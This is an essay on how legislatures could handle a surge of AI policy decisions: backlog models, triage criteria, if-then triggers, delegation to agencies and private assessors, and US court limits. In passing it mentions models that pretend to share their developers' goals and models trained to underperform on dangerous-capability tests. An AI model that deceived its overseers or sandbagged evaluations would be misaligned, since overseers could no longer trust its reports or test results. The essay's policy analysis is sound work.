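Surges also help mainly with the emergency that causes them. Congress settled all eight prominent issues that came from September 11, and seven of eight less prominent ones. It deadlocked on just under half of the other prominent issues in 2001–02, close to Binder's postwar average of 43 percent for the issues that got the most attention. So the surge did not speed up the rest of the agenda or noticeably slow it.

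### Decisions that expire or come back

A decision can expire while it waits, for instance because a developer has already released the model that Congress was thinking of restricting. (This differs from a bill lapsing at the end of a Congress, since members can reintroduce a bill.) Suppose that half of the decisions left over at the end of each Congress expire:

B(next) = ½ × (B + A − K)

With ten arrivals and K at 4, the backlog no longer grows forever. It rises to 3, then 4.5, and levels off at 6. By then, six decisions expire in every Congress, while Congress settles four. A short list of pending decisions can therefore be a sign of failure if events, rather than Congress, have settled most of the others.

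Some decisions instead have to be made again. Congress used to renew highway programs for about six years at a time. After the programs expired in 2009, it passed a series of temporary extensions, then renewed them in 2012 for only two years because members could not agree on how to pay for more. Binder counts that law as a success, but Congress soon had to return to the same problem. If a quarter of AI laws needed renewal or repair, three new decisions per Congress would eventually mean four decisions to make per Congress. That would use all of K, and the average wait would grow without limit.

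### A correction that comes late

The model also assumes that Congress works steadily whenever decisions are waiting. In Jones and Baumgartner's friction simulation, by contrast, an institution does little until pressure passes a threshold and then responds to everything at once. Suppose three AI decisions arrive per Congress and Congress settles none until 12 are waiting. It would settle none for three Congresses and all 12 in the fourth. Counting in whole two-year Congresses, the decisions would wait an average of three years, and the first three would wait six.

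Estimating K from the first three Congresses would give 0, and estimating it from the fourth alone would give 12, but the true average is three. This is a reason not to read too much into the small number of AI laws so far. A late correction can also exceed Congress's capacity. If Congress could settle at most eight decisions in a term, four of the 12 would be left over.

### Three speeds and two kinds of government

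Suppose AI creates a total of thirty major decisions, which arrive over thirty, ten or three years. The three-year case is ten times as fast as the thirty-year case, the same speed-up as a century of progress in a decade, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers likely. For a system of separated powers like the American one, K stays at 4.

K for a parliamentary system is harder to estimate. A cabinet with a secure majority does not need the opposition's votes. The nearest American equivalent is a president whose party controls the House and can end debate in the Senate without the other party's votes. Baumgartner, Brouard and colleagues (2012), in *Divided Government, Legislative Productivity, and Policy Change in the US and France*, found only six such years between 1948 and 2006. In those years, the number of important laws Congress passed was about 60 percent higher than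 when the opposing party controlled both chambers. Raising a K of 4 by 60 percent gives an estimate of 6.4 for a parliamentary system.

| Thirty decisions arrive over | Arrivals per two years | Separated powers (K = 4) | Parliamentary (K = 6.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty years | 2 | Average of 1 year | Average of 5 months |
| Ten years | 6 | 10 left at the end, 5 more years to clear them | Barely keeps up |
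| Three years | 20 | 24 left at the end, 12 more years to clear them | About 20 left at the end, over 6 more years to clear them |

The type of government matters most when the decisions arrive over ten years, because both systems cope over thirty years and neither copes over three.

The parliamentary figure may well be too high. *Divided Government and Significant Legislation* (2017), which covers Congress from 1789 to 2010, links unified control to four more significant acts per Congress in the twentieth century. Raising K by a third on that basis gives about 5.3, and the backlog would then grow slowly in the ten-year case.

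France offers a more direct but still imperfect comparison, because it has both a powerful president and a prime minister who answers to parliament. A French government can declare a bill a matter of confidence, and the bill then passes without a vote unless the National Assembly brings the government down. Even so, Baumgartner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in output between France's most unified and most divided governments. Their French data also cannot supply a value for K, because they count 846 of 2,764 French laws (31 percent) as important, while Mayhew's list includes fewer than 2 percent of the public laws that Congress passed from 1947 to 1990.

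### What if the limit is disagreement?

The estimate depends on the assumption that past output shows how much Congress can handle, which may be wrong. A Congress that passed five important laws may have had time for twenty but agreed on only five, or it may have faced few problems that called for a law. A good deal of evidence supports this objection. On a measure whose totals roughly match Mayhew's, Congress settled nearly twice the postwar average in 2001–02, when it had more to respond to. Binder also finds that deadlock rises when the parties move apart and when the House and Senate want different things. Curry and Lee note that the average law of the past 50 years passed the Senate with 77 votes, so a bill usually needs broad agreement no matter how much time Congress has.

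If disagreement is the real limit, the model needs a different form. Suppose that Congress has time for everything, and that each waiting decision has a chance p of winning agreement in a given Congress:

B(next) = (1 − p) × (B + A)

Now the backlog always levels off, at A × (1 − p)/p. Majority parties enact about half of their priorities, which suggests a p of 0.5. With ten arrivals per Congress, the backlog would then level off at ten instead of growing without limit. With a p of 0.25, close to the record of the deadlocked Congress of 2011–12, it would level off at 30.

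If thirty decisions arrive within three years, the capacity model leaves 14 of them unsettled after eight years. The disagreement model leaves two or three if p is 0.5, and about 11 if p is 0.25. The two models give similar backlogs for a Congress as divided as that of 2011–12, but more floor time would shorten the backlog only in the capacity model.

An average p also does not show which decisions get stuck. Suppose half of the ten arrivals are easy, with a p of 0.8, and half are hard, with a p of 0.2. The average is still 0.5, but the backlog levels off at about 21 instead of ten, with 20 of them hard. Bills like the Take It Down Act would pass quickly and make Congress look productive, while limits on frontier models would wait an average of about ten years.

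## Sorting problems by urgency and reversibility

When leaders face more decisions than they can settle, they can use planned triage, which means choosing in advance which decisions to take up, which to postpone and which to leave to others. Overloaded agencies also sort their work, often without telling anyone, but planned triage has stated rules that outsiders can check.

Triage doesn't increase the number of decisions Congress can settle. Suppose each Congress faces ten new AI decisions and can settle four. If leaders postpone five, the backlog grows by only one. But if those five return two years later along with ten new ones, the next Congress has to postpone ten to hold the backlog's growth to one again. Postponing helps in the long run only if some decisions become easier or unnecessary in the meantime.

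### Five criteria

Leaders could sort decisions by five criteria:

- Deadline: how soon the chance to decide well will disappear.
- Size of harm: how much damage a bad outcome would do, and to how many people.
- Reversibility: whether a later government could undo the harm, and whether it could undo the policy.
- Value of waiting: how much leaders would learn that might change their decision.
- Help from later AI: whether better AI systems could solve the problem, or make it cheaper to solve, before it does serious damage.

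The table applies the last two criteria, and size of harm, to five decisions governments faced in autumn 2026. The entries are rough judgments.

| Decision | Possible harm | What leaders would learn by waiting | Help from later AI | Suggested order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing weak cryptography | Very large | Little, since replacements exist | Some, but attackers get it too | Now |
| Limiting frontier models | Possibly catastrophic | A lot about which models are dangerous | May come too late | Prepare now, and agree on a trigger |
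| Protecting children from chatbots | Severe for some children | Some, from lawsuits and state laws | Little | Now, if it needs little floor time |
| Paying for data-center power | Moderate, mostly financial | Some, about actual demand | Some, in planning the grid | Leave most of it to energy regulators |
| Regulating autonomous weapons | Large, and growing as armies adopt them | Some | Little, because countries are setting precedents now | Start now, since talks take years |

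If cryptography and chatbots compete for the same people's time, cryptography should come first because the potential harm is greater. Legislators can reintroduce a lapsed chatbot bill, but nobody can take back stolen data. Sorting only by deadline would put chatbots first, because the bills on children's safety lapse on January 3, 2027, while nobody knows when attackers will find the cryptographic flaws.

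The conflict over frontier models is harder to resolve because the harm might be irreversible, which favors acting early, but legislators would also learn a lot by waiting.

### When waiting pays

A simple rule shows what this second conflict depends on. Waiting is better if:

q₁ × s > q₀

Here q₀ is the chance that a law passed now would be well aimed, q₁ is the chance that a law passed later would be well aimed, and s is the chance that the later law would still come in time.

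Suppose that waiting a year would raise the chance of a well-aimed law from 50 to 80 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that a developer releases a dangerous model for download, a law passed in a year has a 54 percent chance of coming in time. Its chance of being both well aimed and in time is 43 percent, which is lower than the 50 percent chance from acting now, so Congress should act now. If the monthly risk is 1 percent, the chance of success after a year's wait is 71 percent, and Congress should wait. The break-even point is a monthly risk of about 3.8 percent. Two people who agree about how hard it is to write good AI laws could therefore disagree about waiting because one thinks the danger is closer.

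AI laws can be badly aimed. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes a similar problem with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters first wrote rules for AI applications, then added rules for general-purpose models. Developers then moved to methods that those rules fitted poorly.

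The rule above leaves out the harm a bad law might do and assumes that Congress would use the extra year to learn. It also treats the decision as a single choice, but Congress could require companies to report their test results now and use those results to decide on limits later.

### What later AI could solve

Some people who expect superintelligence think governments can postpone nearly everything except alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They argue that the other problems won't matter if alignment fails, and that AI can solve them if it succeeds.

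*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this argument for some problems. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, for example, searching by hand for new drugs today achieves little. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also postpone most work on nanotechnology and on technologies that change people's preferences, though they want a few experts to follow both fields.

By their test for the rest, a problem cannot wait if it will arrive before AI that can manage it and more advanced AI could not undo the harm later. For example, someone might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. More powerful AI would not help afterward, because that person would control it.

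A problem also cannot wait if the best opportunity to deal with it will close early, even if the problem itself comes late. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why this could happen:

- Early rules can last. They expect major agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- Some work is slow however good the technology is. Countries need years to negotiate treaties, officials need time to learn a subject, and most political leaders serve for years once they take office.
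- People bargain more fairly before they know who will win. The United States and China might both agree now that whoever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterward.

The third reason depends on how much countries value additional resources. Suppose the value of resources grows with their square root. A guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources is then worth √20, or about 4.5, while a 20 percent chance of getting all of them is worth an average of 0.2 × √100, or 2. A country with a 20 percent chance of winning should therefore prefer the deal, but only until it knows the result.

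Governments can sometimes delay the problem itself. For example, they could agree not to send probes beyond the Solar System for now and use the time to get advice from better AI on how to govern space.

By this test, international rules on autonomous weapons should not wait, because countries are already setting precedents. Other cases are difficult because leaders have to predict the order in which AI abilities will arrive, and observers have often been wrong about that.

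### Building capacity before writing rules

Winter and Bullock propose that leaders who cannot make such predictions should regulate AI lightly for now, while spending heavily on the ability to regulate it well later. They call this "radical optionality" because it keeps as many options open as possible.

Their argument starts from the possibility that AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what dangers AI that powerful would pose, so detailed rules written today would probably miss them. But governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and create legal powers, so they cannot wait until the dangers are obvious.

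Most of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend give governments more information or more skilled people. Companies would report on their most advanced models, the law would protect employees who warn the government about serious risks, and agencies would hire more experts than they currently need. The Biden administration proposed one reporting rule, which the government abandoned after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want Congress not to block state AI laws until it has decided what should replace them.

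The "radical" part is the spending. They argue that, given the stakes, even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worth paying for. This makes sense for money, which the US government has a lot of, but attention is scarcer. Protecting whistleblowers and giving the federal AI testing center a permanent legal basis would each take an act of Congress. These measures are less controversial than limits on models, so congressional leaders could probably attach them to larger bills.

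People who distrust regulators worry that agencies with more power will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials can supervise the agencies, and that most of their own proposals provide information rather than control. They left out broader emergency powers because they think the US government appeared to misuse such powers to punish Anthropic during a contract dispute. Bullock (2026) adds that companies may benefit too, since a sudden public demand for regulation would harm them more if the government were unprepared.

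Supporters of strict rules worry instead that a dangerous system could arrive while the government is still preparing. Winter and Bullock reply that new technologies have usually done more good than harm, and that sweeping restrictions have no realistic chance of passing soon. The second point is stronger, because a good average record is little evidence about the worst case.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht would postpone specific policies on superintelligence until companies have widely deployed human-level AI. Before then, Leicht argues, nobody will know enough to design such policies and few politicians will support them. Leicht thinks it is more urgent to keep politics stable enough for governments to make good decisions later. For example, mass unemployment could turn voters against AI altogether, and countries without access to advanced AI might start a war before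 their rivals get too far ahead. Leicht therefore recommends working now on jobs, wider access to AI and officials' understanding of the technology.

This plan requires a gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Leicht expects the gap to last at least several years and acknowledges that the argument fails if AI improves itself very rapidly. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes a short gap more plausible. If the gap lasted only months, Congress would have to start designing policies when it already needed to pass them.

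### Preparation that never happens

Postponed work may never get done. The federal AI testing center, for example, still lacks the roughly $84 million a year it would need to do its assigned work. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney calls this a trivial sum for a government and blames the shortfall on inertia, competing priorities and a lack of public interest. If Congress neglects preparation this cheap and uncontroversial, there is little reason to trust a promise to prepare for harder problems later.

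People can also get used to each new development. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists warning signs that someone in 2020 might have chosen as reasons to pause AI development, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Models have since shown or nearly shown all of them, and development has continued. The author chose these examples in hindsight, so they are selective, but the post does show how easily people can come to accept something they would once have considered a warning sign.

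Watney's answer relies on the bursts of policymaking that follow a shock, as when Congress created NASA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Nobody can schedule such a moment, but experts can prepare tested proposals and finished legal text in advance. This answers only part of the objection, because a think tank can write a bill without help from Congress but cannot hire government testers or give them security clearances.

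Winter and Bullock's point about political realism also supports preparation. A Congress that won't pay for testing is even less likely to pass strict limits, so giving up on preparation would not produce stronger rules.

In January 2026, Leicht predicted in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that a brief opportunity for federal AI policy would follow the November elections and end when the presidential primaries began. If so, the political calendar sets the deadline for some decisions, however the technology develops.

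### How legislatures sort their work

The US House drafting office already sorts its requests. Burke told Congress in 2025 that the office had created its first "formatting only" track. A congressional office that has already written a bill can request formatting without legal review, which leaves the attorneys more time for other bills. But staffers might skip the review for a bill that needs it.

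Burke also planned a "floater team" of two or three attorneys who would move each week to whichever subject had the longest queue. Sharing staff this way can greatly reduce delays. Suppose two attorneys each take an average of a day per bill and are busy 80 percent of the time. If each has a separate queue, a bill takes five days on average from request to completion. If they share one queue, it takes 2.8 days. But this assumes both attorneys can draft any bill, and few people are equally good at tax law and health law. The office also planned to fill its most urgent vacancies first, so it needed more staff before it could use them more flexibly.

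The British Parliament sorted regulations during Brexit. Ministers had to adapt a large body of EU law, and for many of the changes they could propose a procedure in which a regulation stands unless Parliament objects. A committee in each chamber had ten sitting days to examine the draft and could recommend an upgrade, which would require both chambers to approve it. In the 2017–19 session, the committees examined more than 200 drafts and recommended upgrading several dozen. Ministers nearly always agreed, though they could refuse if they explained why.

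This saved a lot of time. If each debate lasted 90 minutes, 60 debates would take 90 hours and 200 would take 300. But the upgraded regulations did not necessarily get much more scrutiny, because members could not amend them and the House of Commons has not rejected a regulation since 1979.

Legislatures can also set faster procedures for some decisions. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, the Senate can vote to overturn a recent agency rule by simple majority after no more than ten hours of debate. Congress overturned one rule this way before 2017, then 16 in 2017 and 2018, when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency. A similar procedure could guarantee a vote on an AI bill, but the bill would still need a majority to pass.

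Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, should in theory help when a decision is urgent but the right answer is unclear. The evidence on whether legislators really review such laws is mixed:

- The Patriot Act of 2001 put expiration dates on 16 surveillance powers. In 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two was the power that the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that practice when the power came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.
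- In September 2020, the House of Commons debated the renewal of Britain's emergency coronavirus powers for 90 minutes. Members could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole, and they kept them by 330 votes to 24.
- Texas has abolished or merged dozens of state agencies since 1977 under a law that makes them expire. It has a commission with permanent staff to review them. Several other states gave up similar reviews, partly because they took too much time and money.
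- In 2022, the British government proposed that most remaining EU-derived regulations should expire at the end of 2023. Officials kept finding more of them, and the total rose from about 2,400 to nearly 5,000. The government dropped the plan in May 2023 and listed about 600 to repeal instead.

These cases suggest that an expiration date leads to a serious review when someone has the staff to do one, or when new information gives opponents a strong case. A temporary AI law would therefore work better if it also funded an evaluation and spread its expiration dates over several years.

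### Triggers agreed in advance

Leaders can also decide now what to do if a particular event happens. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the basic form: if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer must wait until they are. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer could release it only in a form that reliably withheld such help, and would have to protect it from theft. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, because those who expect no danger also expect the rule to burden developers little.

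A trigger needs a measurable threshold, someone to monitor it and a ready response. American unemployment insurance has had all three since 1970. When the share of a state's insured workers who are claiming benefits reaches 5 percent and is at least 20 percent above its level in the previous two years, workers there can get up to 13 more weeks of benefits without a vote in Congress. Congress has still passed separate emergency programs in most major recessions since then, partly because the trigger often took effect too late.

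Dangerous AI abilities are much harder to measure than unemployment. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps novices build a real weapon, so developers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A rule can allow for this uncertainty by requiring protections when a model seems close to the threshold.

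Anthropic, the company with the longest experience of such commitments, found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that it is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added the protections anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

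Legislators could choose something easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes every threshold as a compromise between what matters and what people can measure. A precise threshold is also easier to evade, for example by training a model to do badly on the relevant test. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests moving thresholds that tighten when AI is advancing quickly, because companies would find it harder to plan their releases around them, though honest companies would also find it harder to plan.

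In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that conditional laws face a political problem because voters reward politicians for visible results, and these laws do nothing until their conditions are met. Legislators might get around this by adding a conditional provision to a bill with immediate benefits, such as one on children's safety.

A trigger could also help leaders notice gradual change. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. Someone outside the AI companies would still need enough access to measure this.

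### Who does the sorting

Whoever sorts the problems can decide some of them without seeming to. A committee chair who opposes an AI bill can say that it needs more study, and a minister can classify a controversial regulation as minor. Outsiders have difficulty judging requests to wait for better evidence, because waiting is sometimes justified.

The companies that would bear the cost of an AI trigger often run the tests for it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how this can distort the results. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing a higher threshold would have required very expensive protections or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Anthropic cited this incentive as one reason for changing the policy in February 2026, when it also dropped its commitment to pause. It now publishes regular risk reports, but it still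 sets its own goals and must get outside review of the reports only in limited circumstances. A stricter response can therefore weaken a trigger if the company controls the measurement.

Companies also try to influence which problems governments treat as urgent. OpenAI's *AI Policy Window* calls for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop, and describes a limited period in which advanced AI can help defenders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that transparency laws were right while the risks were unclear, but that the government should now be able to block dangerous models. The rules he proposes would apply to Anthropic's own models. Both companies know more about the technology than most officials do, and both would gain or lose a great deal from the timing of new rules.

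Governments could reduce these risks by having someone other than the developer measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. They could also publish a list of the decisions they have postponed, with a reason and a review date for each. Legislators then need a way to overrule the people who control the schedule. In the US House, for example, 218 members can sign a petition to force a vote on a bill that its leaders have held back. Few petitions succeed, because some members of the majority party have to defy their leaders by signing.

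## Handing decisions to agencies, commissions and private bodies

Legislators can also shorten their queue by letting an agency, a commission or a private assessor decide. Unlike triage, delegation adds capacity, because the other body can work while the legislature does something else. Suppose ten AI decisions arrive in each Congress, which can settle four. If Congress used one of its four slots to pass a law letting an agency make seven of every ten decisions, it could settle the other three itself. The backlog would stop growing, and later Congresses would have a slot to spare.

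### Why legislators give power away

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can make policy itself by having its committees write a detailed law, which takes time, expertise and bargaining, or it can leave the details to an agency whose goals may differ from its own. Legislators delegate until the extra risk outweighs the extra work it saves, and they nearly always attach limits.

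Epstein and O'Halloran contrast taxes with airline safety. Members of Congress write much of the tax code themselves because doing so lets them reward their supporters. They leave airline safety to an agency because they would get no credit for an ordinary flight and some of the blame for a crash. Testing frontier models is more like airline safety than taxes.

Epstein and O'Halloran checked their theory against the important laws on Mayhew's list, recording how much power each law gave the executive and what restrictions came with it. Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president belonged to the opposing party. The theory therefore predicts that, under a president from the other party, Congress would tightly limit the executive's discretion in any new AI laws.

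### How deadlock can lead to delegation

Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, use game theory to show why legislators who cannot agree on a policy might still agree on who should make it. Their explanation depends on drift, the change in a law's effects as the world changes. For example, a law that covers AI models above a certain amount of training computation would miss more of the dangerous models if developers found ways to train them with less computation.

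Suppose that the strictness of AI regulation runs from 0 to 2. Legislator L wants 0, legislator R wants 2, and a bill needs both their votes. The current law produces an outcome of 1.5. After one period, drift will move the outcome up or down by 0.5, with equal probability. In each period, a legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and what that legislator wants.

L and R would both like to cancel the drift, but neither can credibly promise to do so. If the outcome rises to 2, R has exactly what R wants and will block a correction. If it falls to 1, L will block the correction. But if they give full discretion to an agency that prefers 1.5, the agency will adjust its policy to keep the outcome there.

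| | L's total loss over two periods | R's total loss over two periods |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the law | 1.5² + ½(1² + 2²) = 4.75 | 0.5² + ½(1² + 0²) = 0.75 |
| Delegate | 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |

Both legislators gain 0.25 even though the average outcome is the same, because they dislike large misses more than they like equally large improvements. Each will therefore accept a somewhat worse average outcome to get a predictable result.

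The agency has to be acceptable to both sides. In this example, Callander and Krehbiel calculate that L and R will delegate only if the agency's preferred outcome is between 1.39 and 1.54. Larger drift widens the range. If the current law produces an outcome of 1, the range runs from 0.94 to 1.06 when drift is 0.5, and from 0.78 to 1.22 when drift is 1. Fast AI progress could therefore make legislators more willing to delegate, even if they stay just as divided.

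Delegation works in this model because it is hard to reverse. The voting rule that caused the deadlock also lets either legislator block a bill that would take away the agency's power.

The model assumes that everyone knows what the agency wants and that the agency can cancel drift immediately. An agency that needs four years to finish a rule would leave much of the drift uncorrected. Callander and Krehbiel also find that when legislators can set limits on an agency, the winning coalition uses them to move the outcome toward its own preferences, so some of the fluctuation returns.

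Change can also make a law work worse for everyone, instead of moving it toward one side. In *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, Callander and Martin study this case, in which both sides eventually have a reason to update the law themselves.

### Broad mandates and framework laws

A broad mandate lets an agency respond to problems that legislators did not foresee. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate air pollutants that endanger public health or welfare. In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled that the act covered greenhouse gases, so Congress did not need to pass a separate law. But the policy depended on who ran the agency. The EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare in 2009, under President Obama, and withdrew the finding in 2026, under President Trump.

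British governments often go further, using framework bills that set out broad aims and let ministers fill in most of the substance through regulations. Critics call the barest ones "skeleton" bills. A House of Lords committee objected to one on product safety in 2024, but it became law the next year. Some bills also contain "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers amend acts of Parliament by regulation.

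A framework law on AI could let ministers extend safety rules to a new kind of model within weeks. Parliament would have little influence over the rules, as with the Brexit regulations, and the next government could undo them just as quickly.

### One vote on a whole package

By the 1980s, most members of Congress agreed that the United States had too many military bases, but each member defended the local one. The Pentagon had closed no major base for about a decade.

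Congress got around this problem by giving up the chance to vote on each military base separately. Under a 1990 law, which refined a 1988 procedure, the defense secretary proposed a list of closures. An independent commission held hearings and revised the list, and the president accepted or rejected all of it. If the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the whole list within 45 days. Members could vote to save their own base, knowing that the list would probably survive. Congress never blocked a list in five rounds between 1988 and 2005, and the first four closed 97 major bases.

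The base-closure procedure worked partly because the bases closed if Congress did nothing. In 2011, Congress promised a quick vote, without amendments, on any deficit-reduction plan proposed by a special committee of 12 members. The members could not agree on a plan, so Congress had nothing to vote on. They disagreed about the goal itself, with one party resisting higher taxes and the other resisting cuts to benefits.

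Limits on frontier AI models are more like deficit reduction than military base closures, because legislators still disagree about whether to have them. A single vote on a whole package might work better for choosing federal sites for data centers, if Congress had already decided to offer some. Even agreement on the goal may not last. The cost of carrying out the 2005 base closures rose from an expected $21 billion to about $35 billion, and Congress then refused the Pentagon's requests for another round.

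### Emergency powers

The executive branch can act within days when a law already gives it emergency powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after its second fatal crash, without first going to court.

General emergency powers are harder to control. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's consent, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 it passed one to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed it. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force.

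Courts can stop an emergency measure, but often only long after it takes effect. In 2025, Trump imposed tariffs on most countries under a 1977 emergency law. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026, about a year after the first tariffs began, that the law did not authorize them. A president who used a loosely worded emergency law to block an AI model would run the same legal risk.

### Leaving decisions to the states

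States can work on AI at the same time as Congress and each other, and they can test different rules before Congress chooses one. But a company may have to follow many conflicting rules, and a state can't do much about a model run from abroad.

In 1967, Congress let California set stricter limits on car pollution than the federal government, and in 1977 it let other states copy California's limits. This compromise meant that manufacturers faced at most two sets of rules rather than fifty. But a later Congress can withdraw such permission, as Congress and Trump did with three of California's vehicle rules in 2025.

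### Private assessors

Governments can also delegate technical judgments to private firms. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system for AI in which:

- the government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate
- it licenses private regulators, which develop their own methods of achieving that result
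- every AI developer has to buy oversight from one of them
- the government checks the results and takes licenses away from regulators that fall short

Elected officials would still decide how much risk to accept, while private regulators could pay the salaries that attract technical experts. Policy Gradients makes a similar argument for the licensed assessors in the main congressional AI bill. It expects developers to avoid assessors known for being slow or incompetent, and assessors to work carefully because they could lose their licenses.

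Developers may instead look for the most lenient assessor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution when 59 percent actually did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

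A government could assign AI auditors and pay them centrally just as easily, but rechecking their work would be much harder. The researchers in Gujarat could measure a smokestack again. If a government accepted a 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a careless assessor let the risk rise to 1 in 100, it would take an average of 100 years for a catastrophe to reveal the mistake. The government would therefore have to judge assessors by their methods, and it would need some experts of its own to do that.

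The table gives a rough comparison of the main forms of delegation.

| Form | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agency mandate | Often years for a major rule | High if the agency has enough staff | Public comments, courts and congressional oversight | Slow, because the agency has to write a new rule |
| British framework law | Weeks to months | Depends on the department | Ministers answer to Parliament, which can't amend regulations | Easy for the next minister |
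| Package commission | Several months or more | Can be high | One vote on everything | Low once officials carry out the package |
| Emergency order | Hours to days | Whatever officials already have | Weak at first | Easy in law, but executives often renew orders |
| State laws | Varies, with many states working at once | Uneven | State voters and courts | Moderate, one state at a time |
| Private assessors | Days to months per assessment | Potentially the highest | Indirect, through licenses | Easy to drop one firm, hard to replace them all |

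### What American courts allow

The oldest legal objection to delegation is that only the legislature may make laws. The political scientist Mathew McCubbins traces this "nondelegation doctrine" to the followers of Thomas Jefferson. The doctrine has rarely stopped Congress from delegating since the 1930s, because the Supreme Court accepts a delegation if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In 2025, the Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company helped calculate the fees, because a federal agency kept the final decision. Private AI assessors would be legally safest in a similar role, advising an official who makes the final decision.

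Other doctrines limit agencies more in practice. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the "major questions doctrine," ruling that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political significance. An agency that used an old, general law to restrict AI models would therefore risk losing in court, so more decisions go back to Congress. The risk would be much lower if a new law plainly gave the agency this power.

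In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year practice in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Agencies are likely to spend longer defending their legal reasoning in each rule, and companies have more reason to sue. Congress can limit the effect by expressly letting an agency define a term or set a standard, because courts still respect Congress's decision to delegate. But legislators then have to foresee which terms will matter.

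The Court has also given presidents more control over independent agencies. A 1935 decision allowed Congress to protect members of some commissions from being fired without good cause. In May 2025, the Court let Trump remove members of two labor boards while their lawsuits continued. In September 2025, it let him remove Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, while her lawsuit continued, and agreed to reconsider the 1935 decision.

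Greater presidential control can make an agency faster, because its leaders spend less time resisting the White House. But it also increases the risk of passing a law that relies on an AI commission's independence, and could make legislators less willing to pass one. In Callander and Krehbiel's example, the two sides will delegate only to an agency whose policy preferences fall within a narrow range. A president who can replace the agency's leaders can move it outside that range.

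### Who could stop a dangerous model?

The two best-known federal AI proposals of 2026 rely on the Commerce Department, which already answers to the president. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The other proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices. Politico revealed it on October 16, and the company confirmed the draft was its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text with blanks for some penalties and deadlines.

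| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁵ |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Danger required | Present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable, imminent risk of similar harm |
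| Length of the first block | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| Role of judges | Overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decide every question without deferring to the department |
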